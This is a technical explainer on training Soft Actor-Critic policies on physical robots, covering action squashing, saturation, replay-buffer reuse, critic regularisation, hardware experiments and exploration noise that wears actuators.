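Clipping, the simpler way to enforce an action limit, replaces any command above 10 N m with 10 N m. It enforces the limit just as firmly, but it impairs learning. Suppose an unsquashed policy has a mean of 8 N m and a standard deviation of 3 N m. About a quarter of its draws exceed the limit, and clipping turns them all into exactly 10 N m. Probability concentrated at a single point has no density, so the entropy formula no longer applies to the commands the motor receives.

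Clipping also removes the gradient for commands beyond the actuator's limit. Sampled commands of 11 N m and 14 N m produce the same motor torque, so the critic provides no gradient for adjusting the actor in either direction. With tanh, the gradient stays above zero across the whole range. *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* reports that without squashing, its most flexible policy often failed to train because so many commands were clipped. The difference can be small for ordinary policies. In *Striving for Simplicity and Performance in Off-Policy DRL*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) found tanh only somewhat better than clipping in their simulations.

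### Two peaks

The distortion is easiest to see for a Gaussian centred on zero. Up to a constant, the log density of the squashed command is −u²/(2σ²) − log(1 − tanh²(u)), and its slope with respect to u is

2 tanh(u) − u/σ²

The slope is zero at u = 0. Close to zero, tanh(u) is approximately u, so the slope is approximately (2 − 1/σ²)u. If σ² is below ½, the density falls on both sides of zero and has one peak. If σ² is above ½ (σ above 0.707), the density rises on both sides, and zero torque becomes the low point between two peaks. The peaks lie where u = 2σ² tanh(u). For σ = 1, they are at u = ±1.9, which corresponds to torques of ±9.6 N m.

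| σ before squashing | Most likely torque | Commands above 9 N m in either direction | Commands below 1 N m in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | almost none | 26% |
| 0.707 | 0, with a flat top | 4% | 11% |
| 1 | ±9.6 N m | 14% | 8% |
| 1.5 | just inside ±10 N m | 33% | 5% |

An untrained network that outputs values near zero for both μ and log σ has a σ of about 1, so it will command more than 9 N m about seven times a second and less than 1 N m only about four times. An engineer who expects an untrained policy to command mostly small torques should check the initial σ. Starting σ at 0.3 makes near-full torque extremely rare until training changes the outputs.

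### Which command to use after training

The mean action used after training is tanh(μ). Because tanh preserves order, this is the median of the policy's sampled commands, which can differ from both the average and the most likely command. For μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the median torque is 7.6 N m, the average is 6.9 N m and the most likely is 9.0 N m.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Soft Actor-Critic in High-Dimensional Action Spaces*, argued that this mismatch harms performance, especially when a machine has many motors. They tested this on four tasks from HumanoidBench, which simulates a humanoid with 61 commands, 19 for the body and 21 for each hand. The tasks were lifting a weight, turning cubes in the hands and two versions of arranging items on shelves. Standard SAC used tanh(μ) as its command, while the corrected version searched a grid of 5,000 values for the most likely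 command. The corrected version earned higher rewards on all four tasks, over five seeds and up to 10 million steps.

The result does not show that the most likely command is the right one in general. Haarnoja, Levine and their co-authors justified the mean action as an approximation to the most likely one, but the most likely command need not maximise return. It also depends on the scale, since u = μ is the most likely value before squashing but not afterwards. SAC's training already includes the density correction, so this mismatch affects only the choice of a single command from the learned distribution.

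The direction of the correction also matters on a physical machine, because the most likely command is always closer to the limit than tanh(μ). That command is tanh(u), where u = μ + 2σ² tanh(u). With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the mean action is zero torque, while the grid search would pick one of the peaks at ±9.6 N m. When the policy is narrow, the two choices are nearly the same, differing by about 0.05 N m at μ = 1 and σ = 0.09.

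### Saturation

The slope of tanh also scales the gradient that the actor receives from the critic. By the chain rule, the critic's gradient with respect to the command is multiplied by 1 − a² before it reaches μ. This factor is 0.75 at half torque, 0.19 at 90 per cent and 0.02 at 99 per cent. A policy already commanding 9.9 N m therefore responds weakly to changes in the critic's estimates, even when they begin to favour less torque.

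Lin (2025), in *Beyond Distributions*, measured how often this happens by sampling u from a SAC policy, mainly late in training on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six motors. The slope of tanh was below 0.05 in 46.4 per cent of the samples, although the paper's main text gives a figure of about 40 per cent of training steps. On the example joint, a slope below 0.05 corresponds to torques above 9.75 N m. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026), a study of PPO, uses a looser threshold and counts a command as near its limit from 90 per cent of the half-range, where u is 1.47 and the slope is 0.19.

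The two-peaked shape alone cannot explain Lin's figure. A Gaussian centred on zero with σ = 1 would put only 3 per cent of its samples past the threshold, and σ would have to be about 3 to reach 46 per cent. The policy had evidently learned to push hard, which may be the right behaviour. The fastest way to move the example joint between two angles is to apply full torque one way and then full torque the other, which engineers call bang-bang control.

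*Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026) tried to restore the lost gradient in such tasks by adding a term to the actor's loss that passes on the critic's slope without the factor 1 − a². In tests on bang-bang control and the driving simulator MetaDrive, the policy stuck at one limit without switching to the other. When the term acted only near the limits, learning was unstable. These results suggest that the lost gradient is not simply a defect, but they rule out only this repair and leave open whether a policy without tanh would do better.

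### The pull of the entropy term

SAC does have a force that opposes saturation. The density correction appears in the actor's loss, multiplied by the temperature α, and its slope with respect to u is 2α tanh(u). For each sample, the critic pushes u outwards with strength (1 − a²) ∂Q/∂a, while the entropy term pulls it back with strength 2αa. The two balance when

∂Q/∂a = 2αa / (1 − a²)

At α = 0.2, the command stays at 9 N m if the critic predicts a gain of about 1.9 per unit of a, or per 10 N m. Staying at 9.9 N m requires a gain of about 20. Without the entropy term, nothing pulls u back toward zero. If the critic's predicted value keeps rising with torque, u can then grow indefinitely, because the slope of tanh never quite reaches zero.

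Wang and colleagues saw this in simulation when they compared SAC with a version that had zero temperature and exploration noise fixed at 0.3, using ten seeds. On a humanoid with 17 commands, SAC performed much better. For the command they plotted, μ stayed mostly between −1.5 and 1.5 with SAC but was mostly beyond ±10 without entropy. At u = 10, noise of 0.3 changes the joint's torque by less than a millionth of a newton metre, so the policy without entropy had practically stopped exploring. On a two-legged walker with six commands, μ stayed mostly within ±1 in both versions, and removing entropy made little difference.

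They concluded that entropy helps on these benchmarks mainly by keeping the outputs in a range where noise still has an effect. As further evidence, they removed entropy and instead divided the outputs by their average magnitude whenever that average exceeded 1. This matched SAC on five simulated tasks. "Inverting gradients", which shrinks an update as an output approaches its bound and reverses it beyond the bound, also matched SAC on these tasks, although it learned slowly at first on the humanoid.

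These findings are compatible with Lin's. The entropy term discourages full torque, but the critic can outweigh it. At Lin's threshold and α = 0.2, the critic must predict a gain of about 8 per unit of a, which is probably easy to exceed in a task where SAC's return was 12,540. Automatic tuning can also weaken this effect. If α falls to 0.01, holding 9.9 N m requires a predicted gain of only 1 per unit of a.

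### Other bounded policies

The simplest alternative keeps the Gaussian and replaces tanh. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (Thilges, Celik and colleagues, 2026) uses the error function, erf, which also runs from −1 to 1. Erf turns a zero-mean Gaussian with variance ½ into an exactly uniform distribution, so an untrained policy can start with no preference among torques. Its correction term pulls u back toward zero with a strength proportional to u, whereas the pull from tanh levels off. This makes the policy less vulnerable to an occasional extreme slope from the critic.

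Thilges and colleagues compared the two functions in simulation with a diffusion policy, which builds each command through a series of random steps. The functions scored similarly on simple control tasks, but erf did significantly better on humanoids. The researchers expect some of erf's advantages to carry over to SAC's Gaussian policy, but these experiments did not test that. Even with a uniform start, the commands are not gentle, since a tenth of them exceed 9 N m.

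A policy can instead use a distribution that is bounded from the outset. A truncated Gaussian discards everything outside the permitted range and rescales the rest, so its peak stays at μ as long as μ is inside the range. *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (Liao, Yu and Yang, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Stolz and colleagues that reports significant gains from truncated Gaussians on benchmark tasks with action limits. A Beta distribution covers a fixed interval and has two adjustable shape parameters. Lin objects that Beta policies scale poorly to many commands and lack an efficient way to pass gradients through the random draw. Liao, Yu and Yang also discuss normalising flows, which learn a chain of reversible transformations and can fit irregular sets of permitted commands. Lin puts the computation needed for flows at two to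 three times that for a Gaussian.

Lin's method, Geometric Action Control, treats the commands as a single vector. One network sets the vector's direction, another sets how much random direction to mix in, and the method then scales the result to a fixed length, 2.5 by default. In simulation with five seeds, its return on a four-legged robot was 5,633, compared with 4,094 for SAC. It was about level with SAC on HalfCheetah, at 12,750 against 12,540, and did worse on a one-legged hopper and a pushing task.

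The method does not enforce a separate limit on each motor. If six commands all lie between −1 and 1, the vector they form has a length of at most √6, or about 2.45. The default radius is larger than this, so every HalfCheetah command exceeds at least one motor's full torque and must be clipped downstream. Reducing the radius to 1.5 cut the return on HalfCheetah by 43 per cent. This fits the view that the task rewards near-full torque, and that much of the saturation Lin measured in SAC was useful.

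### Limits on how fast commands change

Many actuators also limit how much a command can change from one step to the next. Liao and colleagues warn that exceeding this limit can make the hardware discard commands, trip its overcurrent protection or permanently damage a joint. Ordinary tanh squashing does not enforce the limit, because it allows a jump from −10 to +10 N m in one step.

Their method squashes the change instead of the command:

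a = a_prev + R × u / √(1 + u²)

Here a_prev is the previous command, and R is the smaller of the rate limit δ and the remaining distance to the action limit in the direction of the change. Suppose the example joint may change its torque by at most 2 N m per command and the last torque was 9 N m. R is then 1 N m upwards and 2 N m downwards, so the next torque must lie between 7 and 10 N m. The fraction always lies between −1 and 1, so both limits hold for every command, including random ones. The policy and critic need the previous command as part of the state, because the permitted range depends on it.

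SAC's density correction works as before, with the slope R / (1 + u²)^(3/2) in place of 1 − tanh²(u). This slope also shrinks for large u, but much more slowly than tanh's, and a small penalty on u² discourages large values. Each motor has its own R. An earlier method, spherical radial squashing, used one radius for all motors, so in its strict version the slowest joint's limit applied to every joint.

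Liao and colleagues tested the method with SAC on four simulated robots, using five seeds and different rate limits for different joints:

| Simulated robot | New method | Same limits with tanh | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 3,112 | 2,719 | 1,998 |
| Humanoid | 5,620 | 4,868 | 5,204 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,290 | 4,205 | 3,796 |
| Hopper | 2,610 | 2,334 | 2,319 |

None of these methods broke a rate limit, so they differ in performance. The new method's advantage over tanh is uncertain on some tasks. On Ant, its standard deviation across seeds was 788, twice its lead over tanh. Further tests used the manufacturer's rate limits for two Unitree humanoids, the H1 and G1, but these tests were also run in simulation.

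### A bounded command and an unbounded state

All the squashing functions above guarantee that each command stays within its limits, regardless of what the networks have learned or how large the random draw is. This protects against faults that a single excessive command would cause, but it does not bound the machine's state. In the H1 simulations on rough ground, the new method kept commands within every rate limit, yet the robot still fell in 48.7 per cent of test episodes, compared with 58.7 per cent for tanh and 70.2 per cent for clipping.

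A rate limit can make a state limit harder to meet. Without a rate limit, the example joint can stop within 0.4 rad when coasting at 4 rad/s. If its torque can change by only 2 N m per command, full braking takes five commands to build up and the joint needs about 0.55 rad to stop. Under the same rate limit, it needs about 1.2 rad if it is accelerating at full torque when braking starts.

At 0.7 rad and 4 rad/s, squashing allows every torque from −10 to +10 N m, and all of them lead to a collision with the stop. At 0.55 rad, torques from −10 to −3.7 N m would keep the joint in a viable state, but squashing still allows the whole range. An engineer could set −10 and −3.7 as the minimum and maximum in the rescaling formula, and every sampled torque would then brake the joint hard enough. But these limits change with angle and speed, and calculating them requires a model of how the joint moves,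 which SAC does not learn.

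## Why replaying old experience helps when trials are costly

SAC trains repeatedly on the transitions in its replay buffer instead of using a model. *Enabling Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (Raffin, 2025) describes the buffer as a fixed-length queue. Once it is full, each new transition replaces the oldest. A buffer that holds a million transitions could store about five and a half hours of the example joint's operation before discarding any.

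### Why old transitions stay valid

In the iteration described earlier, a torque of 2.45 N m moved the joint from 0.5 to 0.521 rad. An hour later, the policy might command 4 N m in the same state. The old record of what 2.45 N m does there is still accurate, because the motion depends on the joint and the torque, not on which policy chose the torque.

The soft Bellman update needs only that fact. Its target uses the reward r and next state s′ from the buffer, but the next torque a′ is sampled from the current policy. The update therefore estimates the return from applying 2.45 N m once and then following the current policy. The actor's update uses only states from the buffer, with torques sampled from the current policy. Haarnoja and colleagues could therefore train both the actor and the critics entirely on off-policy data.

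A standard policy gradient has no critic that can separate one torque from what followed it. It estimates

∇J = E[ ∇log π(a|s) × G ]

where the average runs over commands that the current policy draws, and G is the return that followed each one. An old episode fails on both counts. An earlier policy drew its commands, and G includes the results of that policy's later mistakes. If the joint hit the stop at the end of the episode because the old policy braked too late, G blames the early torques for a collision that today's policy might avoid.

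Weights can in principle correct for the difference between the old and new policies. Each old command is weighted by how much more likely the new policy is to choose it than the old one was, and an episode's weight is the product of its commands' weights. If the mean torque has since shifted by half a standard deviation in every state, the typical weight after 100 commands, or two seconds, is about four millionths. A few episodes with enormous weights then dominate the average, which makes the estimate useless. PPO avoids the long product by weighting single steps and keeping each policy change small, but it then needs new samples frequently, as the robotics survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes.

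Old transitions go out of date when the machine changes. The Open Ant's feet wore through and its floor grew dusty, so transitions recorded at the start of a trial came from a robot with different grip. A safety layer that replaces commands also complicates replay, because the motor then applies a different torque from the one the policy chose.

### How often SAC reuses a transition

The amount of reuse depends on the batch size B and the update-to-data ratio U, which is the number of gradient updates per command. If the buffer never overflows, SAC will have drawn a transition stored at step t about B × U × ln(T/t) times by step T. The table assumes a batch of 256, a run of 20,000 steps and a first update at step 1,000.

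| Updates per command | Average draws per transition | Stored at step 1,000 | Stored at step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 240 | about 770 | about 180 |
| 4 | about 970 | about 3,100 | about 710 |
| 20 | about 4,900 | about 15,300 | about 3,500 |

Drawing the same transition repeatedly is useful because each draw uses a new a′ and more recent target networks. A transition that improved the critic little at first can improve it more once the estimated value of the next state is accurate. But replay cannot show what a torque of −8 N m would have done in that state if it was never applied there.

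The table also shows that, under uniform sampling, the oldest transitions get over four times as many draws as those from the middle of the run. These oldest transitions come from random commands or a barely trained policy.

### The hardware runs of 2018

Two experiments by Haarnoja and colleagues showed early on that replay could make learning on hardware practical. In one, the Minitaur, a robot with eight motors, practised for two hours, taking 160,000 steps over about 400 episodes. The robot's own computer collected the data while a workstation trained the networks and periodically sent back a new policy. The reward favoured forward speed and penalised sharp accelerations, as well as steep pitch and tucking the front legs under the body, the two most common failures that required a person to reset the robot. After training only on a flat floor, the robot also walked up and down a slope,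 pushed through wooden blocks and stepped down stairs.

In the second experiment, a three-fingered hand with nine joints learned to turn a valve to a set position. Learning from camera images took 300,000 steps and 20 hours, including resets and network training. With direct readings of the valve's position, it took 3 hours. Zhu and colleagues had earlier reported 7.4 hours for PPO on the same task.

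SAC appears to have learned about two and a half times as fast as PPO, but the figures come from separate papers, and the algorithms differ in more than replay. The choice of sensor made a larger difference, almost sevenfold, within a single study.

*A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) reports that a 2020 follow-up on the Minitaur needed about half as many samples with the same basic algorithm. It attributes the reduction to training after every step instead of in a separate, delayed process. A replay buffer helps less if the robot keeps acting on an old policy that has not yet been trained on the new data.

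### What limits reuse

If each transition can support hundreds of updates, an engineer might try thousands. Three problems get in the way.

The critic is a network fitted to recorded torques, so its estimate for any torque the machine has not tried is an extrapolation. Raffin explains that the overestimates an actor exploits usually lie in regions the buffer covers poorly. These errors also spread through the critics' targets. If the critic overrates the next state by 5, the target for the current state is 4.95 too high. New experience can correct the error, but at 20 updates per command it has many more chances to spread before the next measurement arrives.

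In *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared critics' estimates with the returns that simulated robots later received. When they raised SAC's updates per environment step from 1 to 20, it performed poorly on the two hardest tasks, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The critics' average error fluctuated during training, and the error varied greatly between states and commands. This variation matters more than the average error because it can change which torque looks best.

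A second problem is overfitting to early data. At the start, the buffer holds only a few transitions, and the critic can fit their peculiarities closely. The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) calls this primacy bias and says high ratios make it worse. *Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (2026) also places the risk early in learning and predicts that it will ease as the data grows.

The third is loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn from new targets. Its usual symptoms are *dormant* units, which hardly respond to any input, and a fall in the number of independent features a layer represents. Researchers have often grouped these symptoms with runaway Q-values. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separated the two across 612 simulated training runs, most of them with SAC.

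The critics in these experiments were deliberately fragile, eight times as wide as SAC's usual 256 units and without normalisation. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, more than three quarters of the critic's units went dormant at 16 updates per step, yet the return kept rising. On a two-legged walker at only 4 updates per step, Q-values grew until the critic's error exceeded a safety threshold in 31 of 64 runs, which differed mainly in their random seeds. Fast early growth in Q-values predicted which runs would fail, although only moderately well on the walker, while the share of dormant units did not.

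The failures do not carry over directly to ordinary SAC. With standard networks and batches, Q-values on the same walker stayed bounded at 16 updates per step, at least over 40,000 steps. Engineers should monitor the size of the Q-values, which SAC already computes in every update.

### Critic ensembles, dropout and normalisation

Chen and colleagues' own remedy, REDQ, trains ten critics and updates each one 20 times per step. For every update, it picks two critics at random and uses the smaller of their estimates in the target. All ten critics learn from that target, and the actor learns from the average of their estimates.

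Using two critics in the target counters overestimation, and averaging all ten reduces noise. If the critics' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the smaller of two estimates is 0.56 too low on average, which offsets the actor's preference for overrated commands. The smallest of all ten would be 1.54 too low on average. Adding critics to the ensemble makes the average steadier without changing the 0.56 figure. In simulation, REDQ learned about as fast as a leading method that generated extra data with a learned model of the robot, and much faster than standard SAC.

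REDQ's ten critics need a lot of computation. *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues, 2021) replaced them with two critics that use dropout and layer normalisation, a method called DroQ. Dropout switches off random units on each pass, so a single network produces slightly different estimates each time, as an ensemble would. Layer normalisation rescales the activity within a layer to a standard average and spread, which, for given weights, limits how large the critic's output can become, even for a torque far from the data. DroQ roughly matched REDQ's returns from the same amount of data. With 20 updates per step, each step took about 0.95 s for DroQ, 2.3 s for REDQ and 0.9 s for SAC.

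Smith and colleagues then tested which techniques mattered, using a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. Plain SAC with 20 critic updates per step needed about 30,000 samples to reach the target speed, an improvement on one update per step. REDQ needed about 5,000 fewer. Dropout alone did about as well as REDQ, and layer normalisation alone did better. They concluded that using some form of regularisation mattered more than which technique was chosen.

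The real robot first took 1,000 random actions. The algorithm then sent 20 commands a second, making 20 critic updates and one actor update between commands. In all four runs on flat ground, the robot learned to walk from fewer than 20,000 samples, an eighth of the Minitaur's data, although it has more joints. Those samples amount to about 17 minutes of data, and training took about 20 minutes in total. The robot also learned to walk on a memory-foam mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail, with one run on each.

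Computing speed was part of the result. The robot needed 400 critic updates a second, and an optimised program on a laptop performed 2,400. The example joint, at 50 commands a second, would need 1,000 updates a second.

To learn to walk efficiently from replayed experience, the robot also needed a well-chosen set of permitted commands. Smith and colleagues restricted each joint to a narrow range around a standing pose. In simulation, the robot made no progress without that restriction, even with the same algorithm.

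### Resets and prior data

A reset tackles overfitting and lost plasticity directly. It discards the critic's weights, keeps the buffer and trains a new critic on the stored data. In Bu and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiment, runs with repeated critic resets ended with higher returns than runs without them for all six matched seeds. Resets depend on replay because, without a buffer, what the old critic had learned would be lost. On a physical machine, stopping the motors until the new critic has caught up would be sensible, because the actor would otherwise train against nearly random values.

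Data collected beforehand can also reduce the number of new trials. RLPD, the method in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023), fills half of each batch with prior data, such as demonstrations, and half with new experience. It also uses a high update-to-data ratio and layer normalisation.

The fixed split ensures that new experience makes up a large share of each batch, even when the archive is much larger. If 100,000 old transitions and 1,000 new ones shared a single buffer, a batch of 256 sampled uniformly would contain only about two or three new transitions, while RLPD's batch contains 128. In simulated locomotion with plenty of mediocre prior data, simply loading the archive into the buffer helped at first, but later progress was poor. The paper suggests that the batches contained too little recent data.

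*SERL* (2024) is a software package for physical robots built around RLPD. According to *Physical AI*, robots using it learned assembly, cable routing and moving objects in 25 to 50 minutes, with near-perfect success. SERL also automates rewards and resets, so these times don't depend on the algorithm alone. They also leave out the time a person spends giving demonstrations for the prior data.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

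Newer methods keep the high ratio but stabilise the critic differently. For learning on real robots, Raffin's 2025 thesis still recommends DroQ, along with a SAC variant that predicts a distribution of returns. It also points to CrossQ, which drops the target networks and uses batch normalisation. Bu and colleagues list BRO and SimBa, which combine larger critics with normalisation. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* describes a SAC-based method that normalises the critic's features and has run at ratios of up to 32.

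When Bu and colleagues added layer normalisation to their oversized critic on the walker, none of 32 runs diverged, compared with 17 of 32 without it, but the median return was lower. They also tried stopping runs whose Q-values grew too quickly in the first 15,000 steps, which saved about a tenth of the training steps on new seeds. This rule needs a threshold calibrated on many runs of the same task, which a laboratory with one robot is unlikely to have.

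Other recent methods change the data used to train the critic. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) lowers the weight of samples as they age, which counteracts the bias towards early data shown in the table above. In simulated humanoid tasks, this preserved the network's ability to learn, mainly in the middle and late stages of training. *The Courage to Stop* (2025) ends unpromising episodes early so that fewer useless transitions enter the buffer. This could also save machine time on hardware, though the evidence comes from simulation.

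Kleuker and colleagues get more from each stored sequence. Standard SAC learns from single transitions, so each update passes information about a reward back only one step. Kleuker and colleagues trained critics on segments of several consecutive transitions, using a *λ-return*, which averages predictions made over one step, two steps and so on. Strictly speaking, these segments are not valid for the current policy, because the later commands in them came from older policies. Yet using them without any correction improved performance, most clearly in continuous control. The study also tested the same kind of critic on fresh data only, but the gain came from the version that used replayed data.

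Data efficiency matters less in simulation, where on-policy methods have long been the usual choice. But Seo and colleagues showed that SAC can work well there too.

### The Open Ant, with and without replay

The Open Ant experiments are a useful test of replay because they include a successful algorithm with no replay buffer. The standard robot weighs 1.2 kg and has eight motors. It receives 24 measurements, including joint angles, joint speeds and the direction of its goal, and an overhead camera measures its progress. Its reward is the distance it moves in the required direction. Lupu and colleagues ran ten SAC trials and, on the standard robot, five 80-minute trials of SARSA(λ), an on-policy algorithm.

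SAC sent a command every 0.12 s, or about 40,000 per trial. Each command set target angles for the joints, within ranges of 20 degrees at the knee and 45 at the hip. The team used batches of 256 transitions and a buffer that could hold a million, so it never discarded any experience. With one update per command, the average transition was used in about 240 updates.

They made four changes to a standard implementation of SAC:

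- They cut the random commands before learning from 5,000 to 2,000, or from ten minutes to four. Performance was comparable, and the robot made 3,000 fewer random movements that could have damaged it.
- They added layer normalisation to the actor and critics. In 30 simulated runs, this sped up learning and made the results more consistent.
- They multiplied the rewards by 100, because learning on the hardware was poor without scaling.
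- They adjusted the return so that it depended less on the time between commands.

A plausible reason the rewards needed scaling is that automatic temperature tuning, which should compensate for their size, takes time to do so. The robot's rewards were a few thousandths of a metre per step. If α starts at 1 and changes by about 0.1 per cent per update, a hundredfold reduction takes some 4,600 updates, or nine minutes of an 80-minute trial. Entropy would dominate the objective until then. The team did not test this explanation.

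All ten SAC trials ended with stable walking. The learning curves plot average speed over a two-minute window and mark each pause to untangle the cables. The SAC trials had more of these pauses than the SARSA(λ) trials, but the robots also moved more under SAC.

SARSA(λ) updates its Q-values using the next command its current policy selects, then discards the transition. Its *eligibility traces* spread each update over recent decisions, giving older ones less credit. With the team's settings, the credit fades over about 26 decisions, or 13 s. The algorithm reached 2 to 4 cm/s within about an hour in all five trials.

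Replay was therefore not necessary for this robot to learn to walk in about an hour, but SARSA(λ) had other help. It chose among only eight movements, each lasting half a second, which the team had designed by watching how animals and other robots walk. Movements that coordinated two legs worked best. SARSA(λ) made 9,600 decisions in a trial, about a quarter as many as SAC, and used a simple linear function instead of deep networks. The team had also chosen its settings by testing 100 combinations in simulation, with ten seeds each.

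The study shows that prior knowledge can substitute for replay. It does not measure how much replay contributes to SAC, because the two algorithms differ in their commands, networks and tuning. A direct test would compare SAC on the Open Ant with a full replay buffer and with a very short one. The closest evidence comes from simulation, where Smith and colleagues improved SAC by raising the update ratio alone, and Kleuker and colleagues compared replayed with fresh data. Both results support replay, but neither shows that it is decisive on every machine.

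An algorithm that halves the training time would save 40 minutes per trial, but a single hardware fault, such as a loose power plug, can take up far more time than that. During development, the team traced brief losses of communication to a plug that vibration had shaken loose, so they wired the supply directly to the board. They also reinforced the hip covers and legs, added rubbery socks to protect the feet and fitted heat sinks to the motors. One leg broke during learning, in a SARSA(λ) trial according to one caption in the paper and in a SAC trial according to another. A missing screw may have contributed.

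### Fewer trials and overrated commands

Running fewer trials reduces exposure to damage. If each command had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a fall, a run of 160,000 commands would produce 16 falls on average and a run of 20,000 would produce two. In practice, the risk is highest while the policy is poor. After five minutes, Smith and colleagues' robot could inch forward but was unstable, and after ten it took large steps without keeping its balance. It settled into a more cautious walk after 15 minutes. Faster learning helps to the extent that it shortens this early stage.

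Replay also makes a robot learn a badly specified task faster. In early experiments, the same team based the reward on forward speed relative to the robot's own body. The robot learned to dive forward, because falling onto its head counted as moving fast. The team fixed the reward by measuring speed along the ground.

More replay cannot remove the risk created by commands whose value the critic overestimates. Suppose the example joint has often passed 0.55 rad at 1 rad/s, but never at 4 rad/s. At the lower speed, pushing towards the goal at 0.9 rad is harmless and brings a higher reward. The critic may extend that pattern to 4 rad/s and rate a push of 5 N m highly, even though the joint needs at least 3.7 N m of braking there. More updates then train the actor to favour the push more strongly, because the buffer holds no data that would correct the estimate. The critic gets that data when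 the joint tries the torque and hits the stop. This is an efficient way to find errors in a simulator, but on a real machine each test of a mistaken estimate can break a joint.

Taking the smaller of two critics' estimates, or averaging ten, helps when the critics disagree, but they all learn from the same replay buffer and can make the same mistake. Layer normalisation limits the size of an estimate without making it correct. A critic can therefore be stable and accurate on all its data but still wrong about an important torque that the data doesn't cover.

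Replay lets SAC learn from a collision many times without having to repeat it. In a buffer of 20,000 transitions, a single collision appears in a batch about once every 78 updates. For the example joint, that means every 1.6 s at one update per command. At 20 updates per command, the collision appears about once every four commands.

Learning to brake in time takes longer. At 4 rad/s, braking has to begin ten commands before the joint reaches the stop, and single-step updates must pass the penalty back through all ten. A target network that moves 0.5 per cent per update adds an average delay of 200 updates at each stage, or about 2,000 in total. If the critic does not generalise between neighbouring states, this delay lasts 40 s at one update per command and 2 s at 20 updates per command. During those 40 s, the joint could hit the stop again. A replayed segment of ten transitions, like those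 Kleuker and colleagues used, could carry part of the penalty back to the braking point in a single update.

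## What exploration noise does to a machine

A joint can also wear out without reaching its stop. During training, SAC draws a new random number for every command, so the torque keeps jumping even when the policy's mean command is constant. At the default noise of 0.9 N m, successive torques on the example joint differ by about 1 N m on average. The torque jumps 50 times a second, or 180,000 times an hour. Each jump abruptly changes the joint's acceleration, and a high rate of change in acceleration, called *jerk*, shakes a machine and wears its gears, tendons and motors.

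SAC's objective does not account for jerk. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its commands in one state, not how each sampled command relates to the previous one, so noise that drifts slowly and noise that jumps at every step have the same entropy if their spread is equal.

Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the noise causing this wear produces little exploration. A physical machine acts as a low-pass filter, following slow changes and averaging out fast ones. Suppose the example joint starts at rest with a mean torque of zero. Over one second, fifty independent draws move it about 0.15 rad (one standard deviation), whereas a single torque of 0.9 N m held throughout moves it 0.9 rad. At 500 commands a second, independent draws would move the joint only about 0.05 rad, while the motor made ten times as many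 jumps.

### The tendon-driven neck

Raffin, Kober and Stulp saw these problems on three real robots, most severely on the neck of David, a humanoid at the German Aerospace Center. The neck is a flexible column that four tendons pull into shape, and the task was to reach a target position and orientation. The policy received 16 numbers describing the tendons' lengths and forces, the current pose and the target pose. It commanded a change of up to 5 N in each tendon's force 30 times a second. Software kept every force between 10 and 40 N, and a controller regulated the motor current 3,000 times a second. An attempt lasted at most 5 s and succeeded if the neck came within 10 mm and 5° of the target.

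The team first ran SAC with its ordinary noise but had to stop early because the rapid changes in force were damaging the tendons. Friction against the bearings would eventually have broken them. The force limits did not prevent this because they restricted the size of each pull but not how often the force reversed. Even with both limits in place, a tendon's force could cross its whole 30 N range in six commands, or 0.2 s.

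As a baseline, the team trained SAC for two hours with a low-pass filter that suppressed changes faster than about 2 Hz. They then trained it for two hours without a filter, using their own exploration method, *generalised state-dependent exploration* (gSDE). They tested both policies on a fixed trajectory, alongside an existing controller based on a physical model of the neck:

| Controller | Position error | Orientation error | Average change per time step |
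|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with gSDE | 2.65 mm | 2.85° | 0.20° |
| SAC with 2 Hz filter | 1.98 mm | 3.53° | 0.38° |
| Physical model | 1.32 mm | 2.90° | 0.16° |

The three controllers were about equally accurate, given how much the errors varied along the trajectory. The filtered policy was almost twice as jittery as the gSDE policy. But these figures describe the finished policies, and the paper does not report tendon wear during either two-hour run. The experiment is strong evidence that ordinary SAC noise can damage hardware, but weaker evidence that gSDE protects the tendons better than a filter does, since the robot completed both runs.

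### Noise that depends on the state

Before squashing, the two kinds of noise differ as follows:

ordinary SAC: u = μ(s) + σ(s)ε, with a new ε at every step

gSDE: u = μ(s) + θ · z(s), with a new θ every n steps

Here z(s) stands for the outputs of the actor's last hidden layer, and θ is a list of random weights, one for each output. Until θ is redrawn, the noise depends only on the state, so the same state always produces the same command. When the machine moves smoothly, the noise also changes smoothly.

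Suppose the joint's actor has two such outputs, 1 and 0.5, and draws θ = (0.10, −0.04). The noise is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08, or 0.8 N m. One command later, the outputs have shifted to 0.98 and 0.53, and the noise is 0.77 N m. The torque from the noise has changed by 0.03 N m, whereas ordinary noise would have changed it by about 1 N m.

Across many draws of θ, the noise in a given state is still Gaussian. Its standard deviation is √(Σ(σᵢzᵢ)²), where σᵢ is the learned spread of weight i, so SAC can calculate entropy as before. The original method, from 2008, drew the weights once per episode and multiplied them by the state. Raffin and colleagues replaced the state with the network's outputs and added the interval n. Setting n to 1 redraws the weights at every step, while a very long interval limits exploration within an episode. Each redraw still causes a jump, but at n = 8 the example joint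 gets about six jumps a second instead of 50.

To compare methods in simulation, Raffin and colleagues defined a *continuity cost*:

C = 100 × E[ ((aₜ₊₁ − aₜ) / Δ)² ]

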